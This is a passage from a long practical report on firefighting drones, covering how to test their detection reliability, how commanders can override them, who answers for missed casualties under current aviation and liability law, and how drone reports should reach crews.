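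The final is good evidence that, in June 2026, drones could not yet be left to find and put out wildfires alone over an area that large. It is much weaker evidence about easier jobs, because a system that can't find a campfire-sized blaze in 1,000 square kilometres might still be very good at finding hotspots in a shop the crew is already in.

### Why a good test may not carry over to a real fire

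Organisers of a test fire choose where it burns, when it starts and how big it gets. XPRIZE picked a remote, sparsely populated site partly to avoid hazards on the ground, and a team from the University of Alaska managed the airspace. The fires were small because, as XPRIZE acknowledges, a drone can put out a fire that has just started but not an established one. At a real wildfire, residents may be evacuating by car while fire engines arrive and crewed aircraft fly overhead.

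Controlled burns rarely test a drone in the weather in which fires escape, because the officer in charge normally starts a burn only when the wind and humidity are within safe limits. Training buildings often use artificial smoke, which hides a dummy from an ordinary camera but is cool. A thermal camera may therefore detect the dummy more easily than it would detect a person at a real fire, where the smoke and walls are hot.

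Another difficulty with a demonstration is that the people running it choose what to show. An inexpensive way to reduce this problem, based on the XPRIZE rules, is to have someone other than the supplier hide the fire or the dummy, add decoys and leave some rooms empty.

Acar and Baydemir distinguish between laboratory demonstrations, controlled burns, outdoor trials and operational use, and warn against treating published accuracy as evidence that a system is ready. They find that sensors and image software have seen substantial operational use, but autonomous intervention is still mostly at the research stage.

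A drone's results in easy conditions don't reliably predict its results in hard ones, because automation can fail abruptly. A drone that finds 95% of dummies in clear air and 90% in light smoke won't necessarily find 85% in thick smoke. It makes sense to thicken the smoke, raise the heat and block the signal step by step until the drone fails. The crew then knows roughly where the drone's limits are, which is more useful than another successful test in easy conditions.

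Tests are still useful because the person who hid the dummies knows exactly how many there were, while at a real fire nobody may ever learn what the drone missed. A service can combine the two by flying the drone at real incidents without acting on its reports, then comparing them with what the crews found.

### When the drone finds nobody

Suppose a drone searches a burning building and reports that nobody is inside. The chance that somebody is still there depends on what share of victims the drone normally detects and on how likely it was, before the search, that anyone was inside. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

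If 100 buildings each have a 30% chance of holding one person, about 30 will be occupied and 70 empty. A drone that detects 90% of victims will find about 27 of the 30 people and miss three. If it raises no false alarms, it will also correctly report nobody in all 70 empty buildings. About three of its 73 "nobody" reports will be wrong, so a commander who hears that report faces about a 4% chance that someone is inside.

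In smoke, the same drone might detect only 60% of victims. It would then miss 12 people and report "nobody" 82 times, so there would be about a 15% chance that someone is there when it reports "nobody".

If *q* is the chance that someone was inside before the search and *d* is the share of victims that the drone detects, the chance that someone is still inside after the drone finds nobody is

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)].

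The table applies this to three different starting points.

| Chance before the search that someone is inside | After a drone that detects 90% finds nobody | After a drone that detects 60% finds nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (an office at night) | 0.5% | 2% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% |
| 70% (a neighbour says the family is at home) | 19% | 48% |

The commander should react very differently to the same drone message in each of the three cases. If the building is full of smoke and a neighbour says the family is at home, the chance that someone is inside is still close to even after the drone reports "nobody found".

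In the earlier example, a "nobody found" report had to be right more than 99% of the time to justify leaving a building unsearched. If the chance that a victim is inside starts at 30%, even the drone that detects 90% of victims is right only 96% of the time when it reports nobody. To meet the threshold, it would have to detect nearly 98% of victims. A crew can therefore reasonably want to search the building itself after such a report, even if the drone is quite good.

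Flying the same search twice would find fewer than 84% of victims, which is what two passes at 60% would find if their misses were independent. A victim who was behind a wardrobe on the first pass is still behind it on the second. Entering through a different window for the second pass would probably help more.

Assuming no false alarms makes the drone look slightly better than it is. If it wrongly reported a person in one in five empty buildings, the 4% would rise to about 5%. More seriously, those false alarms could send a crew into a burning building with nobody inside.

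### How many clean runs are enough

A supplier's report of ten searches without a failure is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A drone that fails a quarter of the time would still complete ten searches without a failure in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

If the drone fails with probability *f* on each run, and the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

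*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A hundred rule out rates above about 3%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. A drone with ten clean runs may hardly ever fail, but ten runs are too few to tell.

To support leaving a building unsearched in the example above, the drone had to detect nearly 98% of victims. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 126 searches without a miss, all in the kind of smoke where the service intends to use the drone. Each search needs a dummy in the building, because searching an empty building doesn't test whether the drone detects victims. Measuring false alarms takes additional runs in empty buildings.

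The test is still useful if the drone fails once. One failure in 100 runs raises the upper limit on its failure rate, at the same confidence, from 3% to just under 5%.

The assumptions that runs are independent and take place under the same conditions are hard to meet. Ten flights through one room on one afternoon, with the dummy on the same rug, are closer to one test than to ten. Mixing conditions is also a problem. If a service does 300 runs without a failure, but only 30 of them in thick smoke, the failure rate in thick smoke could still be as high as about 10%. A software update can also change how the drone behaves, so runs with the old version may no longer be strong evidence of its reliability.

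The same reasoning applies to failures. If Anduril's system could find 90% of such fires, it would have missed its first two only about once in 100 tries. Taken alone, two misses rule out detection rates above about 78%. But if one wrong setting caused both misses, they are weaker evidence about the system than about that setting.

Few fire services could run 300 smoke searches, which would take 30 days in a training building at ten a day. Services with the same drone and software version could share results if they recorded the conditions. They could also run new software on stored video from earlier flights, which would test how well it recognises casualties but not how well it flies the drone. For a job such as checking hotspots, where a false alarm means only a short walk, a few dozen runs may be enough.

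### What to record

Before testing starts, the fire service should decide what result would count as good enough. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever the drone achieved. It should also record more about each run than whether the drone passed or failed.

| Record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| **Conditions** | Smoke, heat, wind, time of day, type of building or vegetation, distance from the fire, software version |
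| **Misses** | What the drone missed, where it was and what hid it |
| **False alarms** | What set off the alarm, and how long the crew spent dealing with it |
| **Lost links** | Whether radio or positioning failed, for how long, and what the drone did meanwhile |
| **Human interventions** | Who stepped in, why, and how long after the problem began |

Testers can easily leave a pilot's interventions out of the results because these interventions often prevent a failure. If a drone finds the dummy only after the pilot steers it back to a room it had skipped, recording this as the drone's own success would give a misleading idea of how it would perform without the pilot.

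A fire service could time interventions the way Dulchinos and colleagues did. They measured the time from the start of a problem until the pilot looked at a possible response, and then the time until the pilot carried one out. A long first interval may mean the pilot hadn't noticed the problem, while a long second one may mean the pilot had noticed it but didn't know what to do. Better alerts might shorten the first delay, while practice is more likely to shorten the second.

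Their results also show why a test should measure performance as well as ask for opinions. The ten pilots tended to prefer working with the software assistant, so a test based only on their opinions would have favoured it. But the researchers found no significant difference in performance with and without it, although ten pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Comparing the drone with the crew

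A drone that misses one casualty in ten might be better or worse than the crew. Firefighters in the focus groups pointed out that reports from people are often wrong too. In underground mines, the alternative to a robot can be even worse. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues, 2026), which includes interviews with ten mine rescue experts, describes how command centres without robots have to make critical decisions from intermittent spoken reports and partial maps. They have to send in someone wearing breathing apparatus to learn more.

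So the service should test its crews as well. It can hide dummies in a smoke-filled training building and compare a crew searching alone with a crew that has the drone. The hiding places should be equally hard to find but change between searches, so that nobody remembers where the dummies are. The service should record how many dummies each crew missed, how long the search took, and how many minutes people spent in danger.

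A drone that finds fewer victims than the crew can still be useful if it misses different people. For illustration, if the starting chance is again 30% and a crew that finds 80% of victims finds nobody, there is about an 8% chance that someone is still inside. If a drone that detects only 60% of victims also finds nobody, the chance falls to about 3%, as long as its misses are independent of the crew's. If the drone can find only people the crew would have found anyway, the chance stays at 8%. Some benefit seems likely, because a camera may pick out someone across a dark room and a firefighter may find someone under a bed by touch, but measuring it requires testing the drone and crew together.

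Comparing crews with and without the drone may show that the drone makes the search worse, which testing the drone by itself would not reveal. A crew that has just heard "nobody found" may check the bedrooms less carefully and miss someone it would have found without the drone.

How reliable a drone needs to be also depends on its speed and the danger of the building. A drone that reaches the top floor in one minute may be more useful than a better search that takes ten. If the commander has decided that the building is too dangerous to enter, the alternative to the drone is no search. Even a drone that detects only 60% of victims is then worth sending, as long as nobody treats "nobody found" as proof that the building is empty.

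## Deciding who commands the drone and who answers for it

A fire service that knows how often its drone misses casualties still has to decide who can overrule the drone and who is responsible when it misses someone. Firefighters gave loss of control and unclear blame as reasons to hesitate, and a more accurate drone would not remove either concern. It is best to settle both questions before the drone goes to a fire, because a commander there has no time to work out whose orders the pilot should follow.

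The problems of command and accountability are connected, since it is unfair to blame someone for a machine she could not have stopped. But solving one doesn't solve the other. A pilot with a working stop button may still hesitate to press it if she doesn't know whether her chief will back her.

### What an override needs

Overriding a drone means stopping it or changing what it does. The person supervising it can do this only if she has the authority, enough information to know when to step in, enough time to act, and a working link to the drone.

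Suppose a firefighter on a roof sees that a drone is about to drop water on the ladder crew. If only the commander may stop a drop, the firefighter has to radio her, and she then has to reach the pilot. It would be quicker to let anyone at the fire call a stop. Only the commander or the pilot could then restart the drone. Some stops would be unnecessary, but they would usually do less harm than a drop on a crew. The service also has to define "stop". A 400-pound drone above a group of people can't just switch off its motors, so the word might mean "hold the water and climb".

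It is easy to overestimate how much time a supervisor has to intervene. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second. If an alert takes two seconds to reach the supervisor, she takes eight to understand it, and her command takes one more to get back, the drone flies 110 metres before it responds. If the alert takes 30 seconds, the drone flies 390 metres. These numbers are invented, but a fire service can measure its own. Water can't be recalled once it has left the tank, so anyone who wants control over a drop needs it before the release.

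Nobody can override a drone that has lost its link, so the service has to choose in advance whether it will hover, land or fly home. Each option has risks. A drone flying home may cross a helicopter's approach, and one that hovers will eventually run out of battery. The pilot and the crews of nearby aircraft need to know beforehand which the drone will do.

### How pilots step in

Pilots of large drones already supervise highly automated flights, and their experience suggests that the information they receive can easily fall short. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine of these pilots, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. Each pilot described one occasion when they had decided to intervene themselves and one when the aircraft's systems had prompted them to.

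Pilots began nine interventions themselves: three to deal with a fault the system had not yet reported, three to avoid bad weather, two to correct a mistaken input, and one to avoid other aircraft. In the first three cases, a pilot who waited for an alarm would have acted later, or perhaps not at all. Many alarms go off only when a reading crosses a set limit, so a pilot has to spot slow deterioration from the trend.

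Old data can look much like new data. If the video freezes on an empty street, the pilot may believe the street is still empty. Pilots on the ground also lack the engine noise and movement that a crew on board would notice. Some interviewees who had worked close to the aircraft found it useful to hear the engine, which is another reason to let a firefighter standing near the drone call a stop.

Pilots can also step in when they shouldn't. One pilot said that automatic speed and height control seemed to do the opposite of what he had asked, and he felt an urge to take over until he realised what it was doing. Another, talking about a system failure, asked, "Can I trust everything? Is my aircraft still in the air?" Overriding the automation in that state of mind may make things worse.

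Pilots commonly said they had to rely on the automation when something went wrong, because they could not fly the aircraft by hand. They could still change its height, speed or route. Four of the nine interventions that the systems prompted followed a failure of the airspeed and altitude sensors. A fire service should ask its supplier which of the height, speed and route commands will work when a sensor fails.

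The pilots flew medium or large fixed-wing aircraft, and more than half were Reaper crews from the air force. Grindley and colleagues asked only about events that did not have a bad outcome, such as a crash, so the interviews leave out interventions that failed. Someone supervising a small drone in a stairwell would probably have much less time than these pilots did.

### Signals to take over

A pilot who hears an alarm may not know whether to take control or keep watching. Boonyard and colleagues point out that automated systems can detect something unusual, such as a sudden rise in temperature, without making clear that a person should step in. They recommend combining light, sound and vibration, making the signal more urgent as the situation worsens, and showing a countdown to help the operator judge when to intervene. These proposals come from a position paper and rest partly on research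 outside firefighting.

A countdown is only useful if the pilot knows what the drone will do when it ends. If the drone goes ahead with its plan, a pilot who is busy on the radio has in effect approved it by saying nothing. If the drone hovers, her silence delays the plan. Hovering seems the better default when the drone is about to drop water, but it would be a poor one when the battery is nearly empty, because the drone has to land whether or not anyone answers.

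Two people can each believe that the other has control of a drone. Pilots of ordinary aircraft avoid this by saying aloud who is flying and waiting for the other pilot to confirm. A drone pilot and a relief pilot could do the same, and could use similar words when control passes between a person and the software.

### Several drones and other aircraft

A service that buys autonomous drones may hope that one person can supervise several. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire in which certified pilots each oversaw four large drones carrying water or retardant. The pilots followed radio instructions from the air boss, the person coordinating the aircraft, while sensors tracked signs of workload such as heart rate and pupil size.

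The pilots managed four drones even in complex situations. Their performance fell when they had to detect and avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. A pilot who is moving one drone out of the way may miss the air boss's next instruction. The university's account gives no figures for the drop in performance, so it is stronger evidence for having someone else watch the airspace than for any particular limit on the number of drones.

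As a supervisor takes on more drones, the chance that several need attention at once rises faster than the number of drones. If each of four drones needs attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it at once about 5% of the time. With eight drones, this rises to about 19%. At a fire the overlap would probably be worse, because the same gust or bank of smoke can affect every drone at once.

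Researchers and companies are working on ways for drones and helicopters to share airspace. Magill (2025), in *Fire Swarm 2*, reports on more than two days of coordinated drone and helicopter flights in Fort Worth, Texas, meant to show how the two might one day fight wildfires together. Unexpected drones are harder to deal with than planned flights, and DRONELIFE (2026) reports a sharp rise that year in unauthorised drone flights that interrupted aerial firefighting.

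The air boss therefore has to know which drones belong to the fire service, where they are and how high they may fly. The drone pilot also needs an agreed way to leave the area when a helicopter arrives, even if the commander would like to keep the drone's video.

### Passing moral decisions to a person

So far, the supervisor has had to notice for herself when to step in. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) propose that the machine should hand over the decisions that most need a person. A robot searching a building would make routine choices, such as its route, but hand over "morally sensitive" ones, which affect someone's welfare, rights or values. One example is whether to risk firefighters' lives to rescue a casualty. The person could take over any other decision at any time.

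The aim is "meaningful human control", which depends on two conditions. The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. A drone that flies past a casualty because its task is to map the roof fails this condition. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designed or works with the machine to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The drone fails this condition too if none of these people realised it would fly past casualties.

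To measure control, Verhagen and colleagues look at the decisions that the machine keeps for itself and at whether the supervisor takes them back.

| Decision the machine kept | Supervisor takes it back | Supervisor leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Morally sensitive** | Hit | Miss |
| **Not morally sensitive** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

These hits and misses describe the supervisor's interventions, not how many casualties the camera detects. If a drone wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions for itself and the supervisor takes back seven, her hit rate is 70%. If she also takes back 20 routine decisions, only seven of her 27 interventions, about a quarter, were necessary.

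The researchers put their ideas to an online focus group of five experts who had all published on meaningful human control. Two said that the hit rate matters for control but false alarms do not matter much. That seems too relaxed for a fire, where a supervisor busy with 20 routine decisions may miss the next serious one. The experts agreed that misses caused by overload are a sign that control is lacking, even if the supervisor officially had the power to intervene. A single discussion among five specialists can help decide what to measure, but it can't show that the arrangement works.

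The proposal's weak point is that the machine has to recognise a moral decision before it can hand it over. If it doesn't, the supervisor has to notice the decision, which is the situation the proposal was meant to improve.

A follow-up experiment shows how difficult this is. For Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, the team worked with the Rotterdam fire brigade and surveyed 54 people to build formulas that score how sensitive a decision is, from zero to six. When the question is whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the building is hotter than the safety threshold and the fire started some distance from the victim, the score is

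6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building could collapse).

The researchers tested two versions of a simulated robot. The cautious version handed any decision scoring above 3.5 to a human, and the more autonomous version handed over only those above 5. With 30 minutes left, the score is 4.97, so the more autonomous version would decide for itself whether to send someone in. With 29 minutes left, the score is 5.02, so it would hand the decision over. With an hour left, even the cautious version would decide for itself. Verhagen and colleagues meant the formulas to be good enough for an experiment, not for a real fire, but any score with a cut-off will have a point where a small change switches who decides.

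A fire service could list in advance some decisions that always go to a person, whatever the score. If declaring a building empty were on the list, the drone wouldn't have to judge whether that decision was serious. It would still have to recognise unexpected situations, such as a casualty on a roof it is mapping.

Each of the 72 participants worked with both versions in a simulated search of offices. The cautious version left 71% of the decisions to people and the more autonomous one left them 19%, but only 38 participants noticed the difference. Of these, 22 preferred the cautious version and 11 the more autonomous one. A supervisor is unlikely to take back decisions that she doesn't realise the machine is making, so it should be obvious to her who is deciding what.

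Participants rated the cautious version as more moral but not more capable, and it scored higher for meaningful human control. Participants also took back more decisions when the robot explained the possible consequences of each option. Most were young adults recruited through a university and personal contacts, and the firefighters in danger were simulated, so experienced commanders might behave differently.

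### A small say in what the drone decides

Commanders might accept a drone's decisions more readily if they could adjust them a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people with an incentive to forecast accurately chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

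In all three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, this preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes that people could make. So letting people make small changes can be enough to win their acceptance, though it may not give them any control.

Suppose a drone's software estimates a 0.2% chance that someone is inside a house, and the fire service searches any house where the chance is at least 1%. The commander may raise or lower the estimate by up to half a percentage point. A neighbour tells her that a child is in the back bedroom. She raises the estimate as far as she can, to 0.7%, but the house stays off the search list. She could adjust the estimate, but not by enough to change the decision when she had better information than the drone.

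In the forecasting studies, giving people a limited say helped because it persuaded them to use an algorithm that forecast better than they did. A fire service doesn't know whether its drone makes better decisions than its crews until it has tested them against each other. A limited say may still be worth having, for example over which side of a building the drone searches first. But the service should check whether the changes a commander is allowed to make are large enough to prevent the harm that worries her. If they aren't, the service has made her feel responsible for a decision she had too little power to change, and an inquiry may treat her as responsible too.

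### The drone's place in the chain of command

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For a fire commander, the forum might be a chief, an inquiry or a court. A drone can supply data about what it did, but it can't justify its actions or face consequences, so a person has to answer for it.

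Katsiuba and colleagues applied Bovens' framework to their two field trials. They found that people were unsure where the drone belonged in the hierarchy, which left them confused about who was accountable for what. New ways of interacting with a drone caused further problems. The researchers recommend steps for bringing drones into fire services without undermining accountability.

It is easy to be confused about who answers for an autonomous drone, because it is equipment but searches rooms as a firefighter does. With other equipment, such as a hose, whoever uses it answers for how they use it. A firefighter who searches a room takes orders from an officer but also answers for searching it properly. The simplest rule would be to treat the drone as equipment that always has a named person in charge.

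The service also needs a rule for signals that go straight from the drone to a crew. If a drone shines a light on a door, a firefighter may not know whether it is an order, a suggestion or just information. He might reasonably follow it into danger, believing the commander wanted him there. Crews should treat such signals as information unless the commander has said otherwise.

Without rules like these, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. More than half of the Japanese ambulance staff in the earlier survey put the crew in this position. Finding the right person to hold responsible could be even harder with a drone swarm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains that each drone in a swarm follows fairly simple local rules,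 and the complex behaviour comes from all of them together.

Holding someone to account can also help find the fault. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) imagines drones from several countries helping after an earthquake. An operator postpones maintenance so that the drones can fly more often. The next day is very cold, and one drone runs out of battery and crashes. The operator's supervisor asks why and discovers that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator corrects the check on every drone, but a few days later several more stop working, and the postponed maintenance is a likely cause. The supervisor would have missed the faulty check by simply blaming the operator for the first crash, and could leave the maintenance problem in place by investigating no further.

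### What the law requires now

As Grindley and colleagues note, many countries require a human to command a drone and hold that person legally responsible for it. In the United States, fire departments can fly small drones under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules, or as public aircraft under their own authorisation. Part 107 makes one remote pilot directly responsible for the flight, with final authority over it. The pilot must give way to crewed aircraft and, without a waiver, may fly only one drone at a time.

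This divides command in a way some commanders may not expect. The commander decides what she wants to know, such as whether anyone is on the roof, but the pilot decides whether the flight is safe and must refuse to fly if it isn't.

According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, most commercial drones under Part 107 need an individual waiver to fly where neither the pilot nor a network of observers can see them. This seriously limits their use in disasters that stretch for dozens of miles. The proposed Part 108 rules would make such flights routine. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes them as a replacement for the current waivers and exemptions, and lists public safety among the uses they cover.

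DroneXL reported that the final Part 108 rule had missed a February 1, 2026 deadline set by executive order. The FAA sent its final text for White House review on July 10, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the contents were not yet public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the review was still under way, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress. Fire services should plan around the existing rules until they can read the new ones.

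The biggest dispute is over who gives way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to drones, with exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can't easily yield to small drones they can't see. The agency reopened public comment on this part in January, and Ryan adds that a government audit has since found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

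Part 108 may also move responsibility from the pilot towards the fire service. AirData, a drone software company, summarises Part 107 as rules for individual pilots and Part 108 as rules for organisations. It gives a weight limit of 55 pounds under Part 107 and 1,320 pounds under Part 108, so the 400-pound firefighting drones that Cal Fire staff examined would be too heavy for Part 107.

The European Union's common aviation rules generally exclude firefighting flights by public authorities, so national law largely governs a fire service's flying duties. The law on drone makers is more uniform across member states. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers defective software as well as hardware. However, Giessler (2026) points out that it does not cover harm that arises without a defect. If a maker discloses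 that its drone misses one casualty in ten, and the drone performs as stated, the family of a missed casualty may find it hard to show that the drone was defective.

### A drone that wrongly clears a house

Suppose a drone searches the upstairs of a smoke-filled house at night and reports that it found nobody. The drone officer, the crew member who watches the drone's output and passes on what matters, tells the commander, "upstairs is clear". The commander sends her only spare crew to the house next door. Later, firefighters find a man dead behind a bedroom door.

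Giessler lists four conditions for accountability, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: the person caused the harm, knew about it, had a choice and intended it. Nobody intended this death, so the inquiry would focus on what each person did, knew and could have done differently.

The commander answers for leaving the house unsearched, because that was her decision, but an inquiry should judge it by what she knew. The earlier figures for a drone that finds only 60% of victims in smoke still put the chance that someone was inside at about 15%. She would probably have acted differently if she had known that. If she knew how badly the drone performs in smoke and didn't take it into account, she has more to answer for.

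The drone officer answers for the message because he changed "nobody found", which describes a search, into "clear", which describes a house. If the screen showed that the drone had not entered the bedroom, he should have passed that on too. He is less responsible if the service had given him four drones to watch and nobody had taught him which words to use.

The service answers for sending the drone into conditions it had not tested, and for staffing, training and checking software updates. In this version of the story, sending the drone into untested conditions may be the most serious failure, because the service had months to discover the 60% figure, while the people at the fire had minutes.

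The manufacturer is responsible for the drone it built and for what it told the fire service about it. If the manufacturer advertised a 90% detection rate in smoke after testing only in clear air, or issued an update that made detection worse without warning anyone, much of the responsibility shifts from the service to the manufacturer. If it warned against using the drone in smoke, more of the responsibility stays with the service.

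Holding one party responsible doesn't necessarily make the other less responsible. An inquiry can find that the officer used the wrong word and also that the service should never have put him in that position.

The same standard should apply if the commander overrules the drone. Suppose it had reported a person upstairs, she had dismissed the report as a false alarm, and the man had died. A service that blames commanders only for overruling the drone when it was right will teach them to obey it, while one that blames them only for following the drone when it was wrong will teach them to ignore it.

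### Records for an investigation

An inquiry can separate these responsibilities only if someone has kept the evidence, and a commander's decision log won't show what the drone officer saw on screen.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how a combined record could work in an emergency run partly by software agents. In its example, an agent that assesses damage from drone pictures gradually drifts from the conclusions human assessors would reach, but still reports high confidence. The system detects the drift, sends new pictures to a backup agent and passes the doubtful reports to people for review. Investigators can later reconstruct what the agent observed before the drift and who approved each decision that went to a person. The example describes a design rather than a test, but it gives a good reason to keep the pictures as well as the confidence scores.

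For the house, the record would need to cover at least the following.

| Moment | What to keep |
|---|---|
| **Launch** | Who ordered the flight, its task and limits, the pilot's name, the software version |
| **Drone's report** | The pictures, the exact wording, the rooms it did not search, when it took the pictures and when they arrived |
| **Message to the commander** | Who passed it on and in what words |
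| **Decision** | Who made it, what else they knew and why they chose it |
| **Override** | Who tried to intervene, why, and whether the command reached the drone |

Software can record most of this, as long as the drone, the screen and the radio recorder use the same clock. A clock that is 40 seconds out could make it look as if the commander decided before the drone reported. Her reasons are harder to capture because she has no time to fill in a form during a rescue, but she can state them briefly over a recorded radio channel. She should do this whether she follows the drone or overrules it, because requiring an explanation only for overruling it would make following it the easier choice.

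## Making the drone's reports usable under pressure

In the example of the wrongly cleared house, the drone officer misled the commander by saying "clear" instead of "nobody found". The form of a message affects whether a crew can judge it and whether busy people can take it in.

### Light, sound and the message list

The drone in the Swiss trials could mark a victim with a beam of light. According to *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, this worked because the beam stayed visible until crews arrived and nobody had to process it immediately. A firefighter could finish connecting a hose, then look up and see where to go, whereas she might have had to ask for a spoken direction to be repeated. In their own field trials, Boonyard and colleagues also found that firefighters generally understood a drone's lights easily, while audio messages often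 added to overload and ambiguity.

However, a beam can't show whether the casualty is conscious or how reliable the detection is, and it may still be pointing at a window after the person has moved. The Swiss result is also evidence about the signal, not about the drone's ability to aim it, because a hidden person was operating the drone.

Firefighters found the drone's spoken messages useful for moving people, but bystanders in two nearby groups weren't sure which group it was addressing. It might have helped to name the group ("people beside the blue van, walk to the road") or shine the light on them first.

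The drone also sent messages to a screen. Between the two trials, the researchers added a box for new messages and a priority list to the message list, and participants approved of a pop-up for victim reports. The box lets a commander who has looked away for a minute find what she missed, and the priority list keeps victim reports from getting lost among battery warnings. The pop-up probably works only if it is rare, because a commander who gets one for every warm patch will learn to close them unread.

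### Putting the drone on the radio

The Thai firefighters wanted a pilot to interpret alerts that could be ambiguous or incomplete. Boonyard and colleagues also recommend combining drone data with hand-drawn maps and local knowledge where official maps are incomplete. A pilot who knows the area can combine these sources mentally and describe a map coordinate as "the shed behind the school".

Someone still has to get that message to the crews, usually by radio. NRFSN (2018), a US fire science network, explains that wildfire agencies encourage radio over mobile phones because everyone on the channel hears information about the site and can build a shared understanding of the fire. Crews would lose this benefit if the drone reported only to one crew's screen.

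The drone could speak on the radio itself. *Roger That* (Lautenbach and Cauchard, 2026) examines firefighters' perspectives on this idea, and *Conversational Agent for Intelligent Radio Communication Between Firefighters and Drones* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a system that does it. Mohammadi argues that passing messages along the chain of command delays and distorts them and loses time-critical details. The software transcribes what a firefighter says on a push-to-talk channel, works out whom they are addressing and what they want, and replies in the wording that German radio rules require.

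The software classified 96% of requests correctly in good conditions. In moderate noise, it got about one word in five wrong but still classified 89% of requests correctly. Because it makes errors even in good conditions, the drone should repeat each instruction back before acting on it. The software's confidence in its transcription was a good guide to whether it had classified a request correctly, so the drone could also ask for a repeat when that confidence was low.

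A talking drone also has to be selective about when it interrupts, because everyone else on a push-to-talk channel must wait while it speaks. In 60 test cases, Mohammadi's system interrupted for every life-threatening finding and for nothing else. By the earlier calculation, if all 60 cases had been emergencies, this result would rule out only miss rates above about 5%. Some were not emergencies, so the true miss rate could be higher than that. The system has not yet been used in a real incident.

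### Three routes for a report

A drone's report can reach the crews directly, through the commander, or through a drone officer. The Swiss researchers did not time these routes, so the delays below are estimates based on how many people handle each message.

| Route | Delay | Workload | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight to crews** | Shortest, because nobody relays the message | Each crew sorts its own alerts, often with both hands busy | Nobody checks for false alarms, and the commander may not know what the crew heard |
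| **Through the commander** | Short if she is free, long if she is on another radio | Falls on the person with the most other decisions to make | She can compare the report with the plan, but may overlook it or relay it wrongly |
| **Through a drone officer** | Adds a check, and usually a second relay if a crew needs the message | Takes up one person but spares the commander | He can check the picture, but may dismiss a real finding or change its meaning |

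Sending reports straight to crews suits warnings of immediate danger, such as a roof about to collapse. Participants in the Swiss trials raised the idea of a smart helmet for this. *Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders*, a 2025 review, reports that users in one study considered vibration on the head necessary for effective hazard alerts. A vibration can make a firefighter stop, but it doesn't show which way to go, so crews would have to agree beforehand on what it means.

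Most other reports seem best sent through the drone officer. If the drone sends 30 alerts an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check, a commander without a drone officer would spend ten minutes of every hour on them. If the officer checks them all and passes on five, the commander spends less than two minutes.

Having a drone officer screen the drone's detections adds a second point at which a real victim can be missed. If the drone detects 90% of victims and the officer wrongly dismisses one real detection in 20, the commander hears about only 85.5% of victims. Suppose a building had a 30% chance of holding one person before the search. If the commander hears of nobody, there is still about a 6% chance that someone is inside, compared with 4% without the officer's screening. These figures are invented, but a fire service could measure its own by testing the drone and the officer together.

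The drone officer can become overloaded too. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a study in which one person supervised drones through a three-dimensional mixed-reality display. Scores for awareness of the drones' status and safety fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Each drone in the fleet of ten covered almost as many points on its route as each drone in the fleet of five, so total coverage nearly doubled while awareness fell by about a quarter. A chief who looked only at the area searched would have missed the drop in awareness.

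Treating strong and weak detections differently can protect the drone officer's attention. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which a drone with a high-confidence detection stops and waits for the operator. If the detection is low-confidence, the drone sends a temporary alert and scans the area again in the meantime. If the second scan raises the confidence enough, the alert becomes a high-confidence one. Otherwise, the drone drops it.

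Dropping a detection when its signal is weak on two looks saves time over open ground, but it could be dangerous indoors, where someone under a blanket may produce a weak signal both times. The drone officer should be able to see any dropped detections and mention them when he reports "nobody found", because one of them may be a person.

Software can also take over some of the sorting. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants in a simulated drone triage task rated their workload lower when they had AI help, and they gave the AI high ratings for trust. Neither rating measures whether they noticed when the AI was wrong.

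### Explanations often make people agree

Most recent experiments find that explanations make people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at spotting when it is wrong. Having a drone explain why it reported a person may therefore do little to help the drone officer check its reasoning.

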